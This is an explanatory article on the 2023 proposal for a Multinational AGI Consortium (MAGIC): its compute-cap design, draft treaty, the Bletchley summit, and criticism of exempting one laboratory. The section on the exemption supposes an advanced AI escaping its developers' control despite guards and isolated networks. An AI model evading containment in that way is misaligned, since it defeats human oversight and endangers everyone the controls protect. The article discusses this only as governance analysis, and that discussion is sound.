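# The 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) and its reception

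## The 2023 calls for an international AI institution and the origin of MAGIC

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) was a proposed treaty body that would have been the only institution allowed to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Its member states would have banned such development everywhere else and shared the benefits of what the consortium built. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out the full plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that October, after politicians, AI companies and researchers had all suggested international institutions for AI during the spring and summer.

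AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition, and they quote two different descriptions. One is "superintelligence", which usually means AI that exceeds human ability in most or all domains. The other, from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, requires only that systems outperform people at most economically valuable work. The disagreement matters less for MAGIC because its proposed ban was based on the amount of computation that goes into a model, which a regulator can measure, rather than on recognising AGI. Narrow AI, built for one domain such as medical imaging, would have stayed legal.

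### Why computing power looked governable

Developers produce a modern AI model in a training run, in which software processes a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Researchers call the computing power this takes "compute" and measure a run's total in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second performs 10^21 in a million seconds, or about twelve days. In the same time, a thousand such chips perform 10^24, the limit the October paper suggested for everyone outside MAGIC.

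Chips are physical objects, unlike algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hard to see. The largest training runs need so many chips that few organisations can afford them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note that a small number of countries hold most of the cloud-computing industry and the semiconductor supply chain, and that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already using this position to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

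Limiting compute had two weaknesses, both visible at the time. First, Hausenloy and colleagues describe compute as "already monitored", but also write that most commercial buyers could purchase advanced AI chips without anyone tracking them. The two statements are compatible only if the first refers to rented compute, which cloud providers meter for business reasons. Second, according to Ho and colleagues, better methods and better hardware together were cutting the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance about tenfold every two years. The better methods let a developer train a more capable model under any fixed FLOP limit.

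### A laboratory and an inspectorate

Most of the 2023 discussion drew on two existing organisations. "CERN for AI" meant a joint international laboratory, and "IAEA for AI" meant an international inspectorate. People often mentioned the two together, but *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* points out that they would probably differ fundamentally in design and function.

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory. Its member states jointly fund machines that would strain any single member's budget, above all the Large Hadron Collider, and physicists from many countries use them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does not build comparable machines. It monitors nuclear material and checks that states are not diverting it to weapons, while the states run their own reactors. The agency's powers grew slowly. *International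 AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, traces them from a first safeguards document in 1961, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, to stronger verification powers in 1997.

MAGIC took from CERN the idea of a shared facility with pooled funding, and the hope that unmatched equipment would attract the best researchers. Its verification followed the model of the IAEA. Signatories would check one another's enforcement of the compute limit, much as inspectors check nuclear sites. Miotti's TIME article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, also compared limits on compute with the international control of uranium.

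Neither CERN nor the IAEA, however, has a monopoly on dangerous research. CERN leads particle physics because of cost and expertise, and no treaty forbids another country to build a collider. Hausenloy and colleagues write that CERN "retains exclusive access" to its facilities, but that does not prevent others from building their own. The source they cite there is a CERN news item about releasing data from one of its experiments to the public. The IAEA inspects nuclear programmes that belong to others, so its work depends on others having them.

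The Atomic Development Authority, which the Baruch Plan proposed in 1946 but which was never created, is a closer precedent for MAGIC than CERN. It would have had an international monopoly over nuclear activities. *International AI Institutions* groups MAGIC with this and other proposals for joint research projects that would also exclude all other actors from the work. It lists an earlier proposal by Daniel Dewey for a joint international project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, which Dewey admitted might be politically intractable. Neither the TIME article nor the October paper mentions the Baruch Plan. Miotti told TIME's readers that "CERN exists as a precedent for how we can succeed with MAGIC", but CERN is a precedent only for MAGIC's joint laboratory, since it never involved a ban on research elsewhere.

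### April to July 2023

By Conjecture's own account, the idea for the secure facility at the centre of MAGIC came from Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. In April the Financial Times published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes his proposal simply as an AI project modelled on CERN, which could mean an open laboratory. Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), which Miotti wrote in July, refers more specifically to Hogarth's "Island model" and, along those lines, recommends moving research on powerful autonomous systems out of private firms and into a highly secure facility with multinational backing.

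On 22 May, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that everyone could agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability. They also expected the world to need something like an IAEA for efforts above a threshold of capability or compute, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would continue without licences or audits.

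Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already outlined much of MAGIC, but they stopped short of proposing a ban. They argued that the benefits were too large, the costs were falling and the number of developers was growing, so stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. One can discount this argument somewhat, since a ban would have outlawed their own company's main work, but anyone proposing a worldwide ban still has to answer the question about surveillance.

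The political statements of that summer were less substantial than later references to them suggest. Miotti wrote that President Joe Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed an international AI organisation in June. For Sunak's position, Hausenloy and colleagues cite a Financial Times report headlined "Rishi Sunak to lobby Joe Biden for UK 'leadership' role in AI development", which describes a planned conversation, not its result. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, talked of a possible body inspired by the IAEA and in July addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI. Such an inspectorate could let private companies build the systems it inspects, so support for one does not imply support for MAGIC.

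On 18 June the UK government announced that Hogarth would lead its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million and a remit in AI safety. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), said he had agreed to give up personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Britain was also preparing to host an international AI summit that autumn, so advocates of a secure international laboratory now had a plausible route into government.

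The most systematic treatment of the options appeared in July. Ho (2023) announced it on Google DeepMind's website on the 11th, and the co-authors included researchers from OpenAI and several universities. Ho and colleagues sorted the possible functions of an international body into four models:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build scientific consensus in the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does;
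- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, with inspections of large data centres as the most intrusive, partly IAEA-like version;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it;
- an AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and on the international fusion project ITER, to do technical safety research at scale.

Ho and colleagues warn that negotiating verification is "always fraught" and often fails, as it did for the Biological Weapons Convention. The Safety Project is the closest of the four to MAGIC, but it would get its models through agreements with the leading AI companies, which would go on building them. Ho and colleagues worry that companies might refuse access, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the places where frontier models are built. MAGIC would avoid both problems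 through a worldwide ban that left no company at the frontier to refuse access or lose staff. But the ban would need the kind of verification that they expected to be so hard to negotiate.

Miotti's recommendations to the taskforce followed on 21 July. Besides the secure laboratory, Conjecture proposed two limits on the size of training runs, measured in FLOP. Above the lower limit, the danger threshold (Conjecture's "Frontier Threshold"), developers would face closer monitoring, reporting and regular audits. Above the higher limit, the moratorium threshold ("Horizon Threshold"), training would be illegal by default. The government could relax the ban if developers showed credible ways to predict and control their systems, or lower both thresholds as methods improved. Miotti also wanted officials to have the power to stop a training run midway, on the grounds that a finished model can leak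 or be used internally even if releasing it publicly is illegal.

The July document contains all the main parts of MAGIC but does not yet connect them. It places the laboratory under international coordination and the moratorium threshold under domestic regulation, as a British taskforce's responsibility. It does not exempt the laboratory from the prohibition. MAGIC combined the two in a treaty that would prohibit frontier AI development everywhere except at one institution.

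### The authors and their organisations

Andrea Miotti was head of governance and strategy at Conjecture, a British AI safety company. Axiotes and Bolland (2023) call it the largest in the country, though Axiotes worked there. Miotti is also the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful AI. Miotti's affiliations with the two organisations overlapped in 2023. The October paper lists only Conjecture, while *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a set of policy proposals from the same month that includes MAGIC, lists both. Miotti later did most of this policy work at ControlAI, and ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti* describes the organisation's present aim as prohibiting the development of superintelligence.

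Jason Hausenloy gave the East campus of the United World College of South East Asia, a school in Singapore, as an affiliation, but had already worked in AI policy. Hausenloy's United Nations University profile lists a visiting fellowship at the university's Centre for Policy Research, work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on matching the country's AI testing framework to the American one, and a project with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute on what third countries such as Singapore and Switzerland could contribute. The October paper's suggestion of Singapore as a possible site for MAGIC fits the subject of that project. Conjecture also thanked Hausenloy for feedback on the July recommendations.

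In September 2023, Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, who was at Princeton University, concluded in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that no existing institution could serve as a template (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023). They advised the UN to concentrate on norms and consensus, where it had some standing, and not to rush into enforceable rules, for which it lacked the technical capacity. A month later, both proposed an enforceable ban with immediate effect as part of MAGIC. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since the first concerns what the UN can do and MAGIC would have had its own treaty, but the second is much more urgent.

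Dennis stayed closer to the consensus-building side, co-writing *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The UN has also taken this approach. By July 2026, its scientific panel on AI was ready to present its first global assessment to governments in Geneva, according to PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026).

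### The TIME article

Miotti introduced MAGIC to a general audience in a TIME article in September 2023, some weeks before the paper appeared. The M stood for "Multilateral" in the article and became "Multinational" in October. Miotti opened with the first atomic test in 1945 and argued that advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, had widened the "blast radius" of technology to the whole planet. As evidence of the danger, he cited AI developers' own statements, including one on extinction risk that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed.

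The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI facility. It would be illegal for anyone else to pursue AGI, and a global moratorium would cover AI that needed more than a set amount of computing power. The facility would release results only after researchers had shown them to be safe. To make the exclusivity seem less strange, Miotti compared it with biology, where governments ban work on engineering lethal pathogens or confine it to high-security laboratories, but leave most drug research to ordinary regulators. The comparison supports strict limits on a small class of research, but not a single laboratory for the world, because many countries run their own high-security biological laboratories.

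The article also described the calls of the preceding months as a "growing consensus" and presented MAGIC as a way to act on it. Interest in some international institution was wide, but OpenAI's leaders had argued that stopping development was risky and might not work, and all four of the models proposed by Ho and colleagues left the companies in place. Hogarth's secure facility was the closest precedent for MAGIC.

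Miotti ended by writing that the United States and Britain were "in a perfect position" to lead the effort and should launch MAGIC after the AI summit Britain was to host in November. The article gave no figure for the compute limit and did not mention China, which the October paper would name alongside the United States as a possible champion of the project.

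## What the authors proposed in October and November 2023

The October paper supplied the compute limit that the TIME article had left out. It also proposed that MAGIC be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss each of these four defining features and admit its limitations. Two companion texts followed: *Taking control*, by Miotti and Akash Wasil of ControlAI, at the end of October, and a draft treaty in November.

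### Why the paper asks for a single facility

Several proposals of the time relied on auditing a model after its developer had built it. In their case for MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues say this is too late, because a system might improve quickly during training and become dangerous before anyone examines it. They point out that governments restrict biological weapons without waiting for someone to make them. Regulators, they argue, should therefore monitor a model throughout its development and abort training if dangerous capabilities appear. They conclude that development must take place in one centralised facility and be banned everywhere else.

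In July, Conjecture had already given another reason to distrust tests. Evaluators mostly study a model by prompting it in many different ways and find only the capabilities their prompts happen to bring out, so a clean result does not show that a capability is absent.

Both points support control before and during training, but neither shows that a single developer is necessary. A government could license each large training run in advance, put inspectors in the data centre and stop the run if tests went badly, while several companies stayed in business. The paper later makes a better argument for a monopoly. Safer designs will probably perform somewhat worse, a loss the authors call a "safety tax", so a developer that uses them will lose to competitors that do not. A monopoly removes those competitors, as long as the ban holds nearly everywhere.

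### How members would enforce the ban

Enforcement would begin with cloud-computing companies, which rent chips to most AI developers. Each member state would order the providers on its territory to block any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The authors expect this to require no new domestic monitoring, because providers already meter the computing power they rent out. Member states would then verify one another's enforcement, possibly by sending inspectors into data centres.

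Starting with cloud providers is convenient but leaves gaps. Google was both a provider and a leading AI developer, so it would have had to police itself. A developer could in principle split a run between providers or buy its own chips. The paper addresses only the last of these gaps. Over the longer term, members would keep a directory of advanced AI chips and restrict the supply. They would refuse to export the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries outside the treaty and to members that broke it.

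A footnote gives the two thresholds from Conjecture's July document as one way to implement the limit. National governments would oversee training runs that fall between them. Another footnote suggests a "compute bank", through which MAGIC could lend computing power to outside researchers and monitor how they used it.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that algorithmic progress could undermine the ban, so they propose lowering the threshold over time. Each reduction would extend the ban to smaller and cheaper runs, which are harder to detect.

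### Which models the limit would catch

A developer can estimate in advance whether a run would be legal. The estimate needs two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the internal values that training adjusts, and the tokens in its training text, each a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual rule:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

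Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This run falls just below the moratorium threshold. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the limit. A model of this size reaches the limit at about 2.4 trillion tokens.

The figures match real models from Meta. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters, and 15 trillion for Llama 3. MAGIC's rules would have allowed Meta to train Llama 2, but not a Llama 3 model of the same size.

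The moratorium's limit of 10^24 FLOP was already well below the frontier in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates, roughly, from the likely hardware and training time, that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its best model at the time. That is about twenty times the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues call 10^24 appropriate "given current levels of compute usage in frontier models", but don't explain how they chose the number. Legislators have since set higher thresholds, 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York, and used them to regulate models rather than prohibit them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, later reused 10^24 as the limit in its own draft agreement. By then, a training run of that size cost only around a million dollars, according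 to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

### What MAGIC's researchers would do

MAGIC's researchers would start by experimenting with the largest existing models, which were at about the level of GPT-4 and above the limit set for everyone else, but they would not train a bigger one. They would first try to build a system that matched existing capabilities, had a design they could understand, and was "provably safe". If they succeeded, they would slowly expand its capabilities, but if they could not prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

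The paper does not define "provably safe", which could require a mathematical proof or only strong evidence. The difference matters because this test determines whether MAGIC may ever build systems more capable than existing ones.

The authors want new designs because today's models are "black boxes". Developers do not understand the computations inside them, and some capabilities become known only after millions of people have used a model. A footnote names two alternatives. Cognitive Emulations, which was Conjecture's own research programme, would imitate human-like reasoning to make a system's limits predictable. The Open Agency model would separate a system's knowledge of the world from its planning and action.

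Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs, and that none of these designs could compete with a black-box system that had more compute. They also argue that humans are human-level systems and do not inevitably cause human extinction. This argument shows at most that a tolerably safe human-level mind can exist, not that researchers know how to build one.

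The authors acknowledge that successful research at MAGIC could create a new danger. If MAGIC found a way to get the same capability from a smaller black-box model, outsiders who learned the method could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. They could also use it to build a stronger system without exceeding 10^24 FLOP. The authors would therefore have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

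### Secrecy and location

The facility would be among the most secure on Earth. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives. Anyone who broke a non-disclosure agreement could go to prison. Non-compete clauses would bar former staff from similar projects.

The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. It is a poor example because Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb to Moscow while the project was running.

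MAGIC would also need a neutral and stable location. The authors suggest Singapore, because of its technical expertise, technocratic government and good relations with both the United States and China.

The authors admit that so much centralisation could slow safety research, since a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. As a fallback, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. MAGIC would still be a single institution, so the ban could stay the same. The authors add that researchers could work remotely instead of moving to one site, but it is hard to see how if the important systems were cut off from outside networks.

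### Members and benefits

A few powerful states, such as the United States and China, could champion the project with an initial coalition, as long as they credibly promised that every other country could join. Wide membership would make the ban more effective. It would also give countries without leading AI companies some influence over the technology and a share of what it produced.

MAGIC would begin with narrow AI for science, building on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It would check the results for safety, then share them with all members at almost no extra cost. If MAGIC later judged its systems safe enough, it could move on to general-purpose AI, which the authors expect to automate a large fraction of economic tasks. They want members to divide the gains fairly but offer no formula for doing so.

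The scientific results are a weak reason to join MAGIC, since narrow AI would remain legal everywhere and a company built AlphaFold without any treaty. General-purpose AI would be worth far more, but members would receive nothing from it until MAGIC had the safety proof, which might never come. Until then, the main attractions would be access to chips and a lower risk of disaster. The paper cites the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property as a precedent for sharing benefits, which is awkward because TRIPS requires countries to protect drug patents and only allows exceptions.

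Security also limits inclusion, so Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join the ban but restrict the most sensitive research to a few people. MAGIC would select researchers for expertise and international representation, and screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The authors think states would join even without access to the research. However, those states would have to trust MAGIC's account of what it had built and what it was withholding.

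### Emergency powers and evidence of safety

Miotti and Wasil wrote *Taking control* for the British AI summit. *Taking control* proposed MAGIC, the global compute limit, and new safety requirements for companies below that limit. It gave MAGIC wider regulatory powers than the earlier paper had, including the power to set and revise both thresholds and to certify the national regulators that oversaw companies between them.

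A moratorium threshold that is too high could let someone develop AGI outside MAGIC, while one that is too low would delay some safe development. The authors state this the wrong way round. Their case for 10^24 FLOP rests on a 1998 forecast of when computers would match the human brain, GPT-4's exam results, and predictions that AGI could arrive within a few years. These may be reasons to impose a limit soon, but they do not show what the limit should be.

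The most concrete addition is a "kill switch", a system for detecting danger, alerting officials, and then halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would require developers to register large runs, keep a direct line to company executives, and hold regular drills. In one example drill, officials pretend that a new prompting technique has let ChatGPT users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks, and they arrange with OpenAI to take the service offline for a few minutes. A single government could start such drills without a treaty. The switch would not recall models that people had already downloaded, such as Llama 2.

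Miotti and Wasil also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. They criticised "responsible scaling policies", voluntary commitments that they thought let companies keep building larger models until tests revealed a danger. They proposed that a company wanting to train a model between the two thresholds should first have to provide evidence that the risk was acceptably low. For example, it could show that it understood how the system reached its outputs, or that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They took the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate safety in advance.

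But they concede that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". If regulators applied the rule strictly, no company could satisfy it, and the ban would in practice begin at the danger threshold. MAGIC would also need these missing methods to make progress.

The timetable was very short, with most of the major AI powers due to sign a treaty within twelve months, by about November 2024. The United States or Britain would first adopt a national compute limit and emergency system, and the first country to do so would draft the treaty. Governments would consider it at another summit six months after the British one. Members would get technical help from MAGIC, while countries that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions. Miotti and Wasil assume that the major powers, including China, would recognise the danger and agree not to race, but they do not explain what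 would bring this about within a year.

### The draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the limits into legal language. The paper lists Miotti as its only author, but *Taking control* cites the draft as joint work with Wasil. The draft keeps the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP and, for the first time, specifies a danger threshold of 10^21 FLOP.

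The danger threshold of 10^21 FLOP is low enough to cover a model with a billion parameters and about 170 billion training tokens. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times the danger threshold, so regulators would soon have had at least several hundred models to supervise. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of the computation for large models in formats with fewer bits, so a literal reading leaves much of a training run uncounted.

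Article II requires each member to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the moratorium threshold. It names no exempt body, and the treaty does not mention MAGIC. The article also makes no exception for existing models. By Epoch AI's estimate, members would have had to take GPT-4 out of use, whereas MIRI's agreement would let people keep using models that predate it. Article II separately bans AGI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

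Article VI commits members only to negotiate in good faith about an international agency. The agency's main purpose would be to verify compliance, but it would also research "highly powerful artificial intelligence systems" and learn how to control them. It would adjust both thresholds. The moratorium threshold "may be lifted" if the agency gets compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

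The two articles are hard to reconcile. Article II would require any member that hosted the agency to stop it from training or possessing a model above 10^24 FLOP, so the agency would have to gather its evidence from smaller models and theory. This is stricter than MAGIC, whose researchers would start at about GPT-4 level. The treaty as drafted has no exemption for the agency. The later agreement that created the agency could add one, and Miotti's introduction calls the MAGIC proposal "concrete and promising", which suggests he had something like this in mind. Even lifting the moratorium threshold would not let the agency build AGI, because Article VI gives nobody the power to lift the separate ban on AGI.

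The treaty would come into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, so any two countries could start the proposed global limit without the United States or China. Members would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later about independent inspections. A member could withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

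### Decisions left open

None of the three texts explains how members would vote. Small states might want equal votes, and the United States and China would probably want vetoes, but the authors do not discuss either possibility. The treaty provides for yearly conferences in Geneva to review the thresholds but does not state what majority could change them. It also makes the future agency responsible for changing them. The texts include no budget or rule for members' contributions, although MAGIC would need expensive computers and would have to attract researchers from some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

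It is also unclear who would decide that a system was safe. Hausenloy and colleagues do not name a judge. *Taking control* requires both MAGIC's researchers and world leaders to have compelling evidence before development of powerful systems goes ahead, but gives no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The treaty refers only to evidence that the agency acquires, so the agency could end up certifying its own readiness. This is the most serious omission, because whoever judges safety would also decide when the ban could end.

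Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility and the legislation a ban would need. They present MAGIC as one possible scenario, compatible with a scientific observatory or an auditing body, and briefly describe how it could be established. The United States and a small group of other countries would impose national bans unilaterally, and these would lead to a treaty. The American government would therefore have to stop its leading companies before China had agreed to do the same.

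## The summit's outcome and the objections to a single exempt project

Before the British summit began, Miotti and Wasil published a scale for judging it. At an "adequate" summit, governments would acknowledge that continued frontier development risked human extinction. They would also agree in principle that governments must limit scaling (building ever larger models), that developers must first prove very advanced systems safe, and that an international regime was a priority. At an "excellent" summit, they would commit to concrete limits and to ending the race to AGI. The summit would be "insufficient" if governments endorsed voluntary measures and left companies to govern themselves. Miotti's draft treaty went online on 1 November 2023, the day the summit opened at Bletchley Park.

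The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named problems of control among the causes, but did not mention extinction. They promised to cooperate through existing international forums and to develop national policies, which could differ. They did not limit AI training or create an institution.

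A smaller group, which did not include China, went a little further the next day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU met leading AI companies, which agreed to let independent evaluators test their next models. Governments agreed to develop their own testing.

The summit was insufficient by Miotti and Wasil's scale. Their ideas came closest to official approval in a list of "more ambitious policies" that participants put off to later summits in South Korea and France. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. This would apply before deployment, whereas Miotti and Wasil wanted the proof before training. Their scale was also strict, since Britain had published the summit's five objectives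 on 4 September, weeks before the October paper, and none of them involved limiting development. MAGIC was never on the agenda, so the outcome was not a rejection of it.

Few people responded to MAGIC directly. Some readers commented on internet forums, and later reviews listed it beside similar plans. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for compute limits that would fall over time, a joint "CERN for AI Safety" laboratory and a compliance commission. These resemble MAGIC's main parts, but the letter's list of core components did not give the laboratory a monopoly. Critics raised the objections about the exemption and adoption against MAGIC or its companion texts. The objections about compute and concentrated power come mostly from wider debates over compute limits and international projects.

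### The exemption for MAGIC

The argument for a compute cap rests on the premise that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. Critics question why, if that is true, it should matter who builds it. A system that escapes its developers' control is as dangerous in an international laboratory as at OpenAI or in the American military. Guards and isolated networks protect against theft, but they may not contain a system more capable than the people who designed those protections. Exempting one project would therefore allow the risk that the cap was meant to prevent.

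The critics also argue that MAGIC's exemption is difficult to defend wherever the limit is set. If exceeding the limit is certainly harmless, states will want to do so for their own important projects, and it will be hard to explain why only MAGIC may. If exceeding it might be catastrophic, MAGIC can't safely do so either. They also think the exemption is bad politics, since the public can more easily accept a limit that applies to everyone than one that exempts a favoured group.

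Danger probably rises by degrees, not at the single threshold the dilemma assumes. MAGIC would have started with models at about the level of GPT-4, roughly twenty times above the limit for everyone else. People were already using GPT-4 in 2023 without a catastrophe, so MAGIC could probably have worked at that level safely. But a government could then ask why its own laboratories had to give such models up. The best defense of the proposal is that the limit needs a safety margin, because capabilities are hard to predict and methods keep improving, and that one institution can work within that margin more carefully than thirty competitors.

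The more basic objection is that changing who builds AGI does not make it safe. Hausenloy and colleagues can reply that MAGIC would have no competitors and could wait, whereas a company that pauses for a year may lose its market. The builder's identity therefore does affect the risk, but waiting would not in itself give MAGIC a way to control AGI. MAGIC would also face pressure to hurry, both from members that had paid for medical breakthroughs and from fear of a secret project elsewhere.

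Supporters can also point to the rule that MAGIC must stop building if it cannot prove its systems safe. Applied strictly, the rule answers the objection, because MAGIC would never build a system without that proof. It would also make the exemption much less useful, since until a proof existed MAGIC could only study or rebuild systems at existing levels of capability. A looser rule would restore the danger, because some of the people judging the evidence would be researchers who wanted to continue. The evidence would also have to exist before training began, since a system could become dangerous during training even inside MAGIC.

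Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), another 2023 proposal, handles this better because it sets a compute ceiling for its exempt laboratory, which MAGIC does not. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and that nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That ceiling is about a fifth higher than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so the laboratory could train models at roughly the largest scale humanity is known to have survived, but not much larger. The ceiling would need to be lowered regularly, because better methods would let the laboratory build more capable systems without exceeding it.

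Later treaty drafts moved away from an exempt laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt an international research institute, and they cite MAGIC among the plans they depart from but give no reason. Their treaty would still let any developer exceed the threshold if government safety institutes found the risk acceptable. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, exempts activities instead of an institution. The treaty's executive council could, by a two-thirds vote, allow training for specific purposes such as safety evaluations or medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

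The objection succeeds against MAGIC as written because the plan sets no fixed limit on how far MAGIC may go. It is much weaker against a laboratory with a limit like Bilge's.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Better training methods gradually weaken any fixed compute cap. A common estimate is that they cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so MAGIC would have to lower its cap at the same rate to keep the same capabilities out of reach:

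cap after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

After three years, roughly the time since the paper appeared, the cap would be 27 times lower, at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. About forty advanced chips, which fit in five eight-chip servers, could reach it in twelve days, the same time a thousand chips need to reach the original cap. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs a million dollars, so a run at the lower cap would cost about $40,000. Epoch AI counts hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP, all of which would exceed the lower cap.

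Lowering the cap threefold a year may be too slow. By some estimates, techniques applied after training add another factor of about three a year, for nearly tenfold in total. If the cap fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10^21 FLOP in three years, the level at which Miotti's treaty would only begin to regulate development.

At the threefold rate, by the treaty's next yearly review, developers just under the cap could be building systems that would previously have needed three times the permitted compute. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would reduce the drift between revisions to about 20 per cent. But someone would have to measure progress quickly, and governments would have to accept the result. Advocates also disagreed about the initial threshold for regulation, with proposals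 in the review ranging from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's treaty to 10^25, ten thousand times higher, in one by the campaign group PauseAI.

A cap on training compute also does not limit the compute a model uses afterwards. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved its answers by using more compute while producing them. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that year, Miotti cited o1 as an example of progress that training compute does not capture well. He called compute a very good proxy, the best available without a real measure of intelligence, but said policy should not rely on it alone.

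Inspectors who watched only the largest sites could also miss distributed training runs. Developers can increasingly spread a run over many machines, or even several data centres, if they accept a loss of efficiency. A developer who rented chips would still leave records with the providers, but the authorities would have to combine those records across companies and countries.

Critics have not found a better measure than compute. Scholefield and colleagues find problems with each alternative they review. A model's architecture is hard to quantify, the quality of its data has no standard measure, and its capabilities are hard to predict before training. They keep compute as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer inspection. Errors matter less in that role because a harmless model caught by the filter would be audited, whereas MAGIC's cap would prevent the developer from building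 it at all.

Lowering the cap works only until the banned runs become too small to detect reliably. MAGIC would keep its own discoveries secret, but researchers elsewhere could legally keep improving their methods, and the cap would give them a strong reason to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would restrict dangerous research as well as training. This addresses the cause, but governments would have to monitor research as well as chips. A compute cap could still work at first, but MAGIC would have limited time to solve the safety problem before the cap became very hard to enforce.

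### Whether states would join

One early reaction to the TIME article was that the design hardly mattered because the proposal lacked support from the major countries and companies. The MAGIC proposal's only plan for winning that support was to move from national bans to a treaty, with technical help for members and export controls on countries that stayed out.

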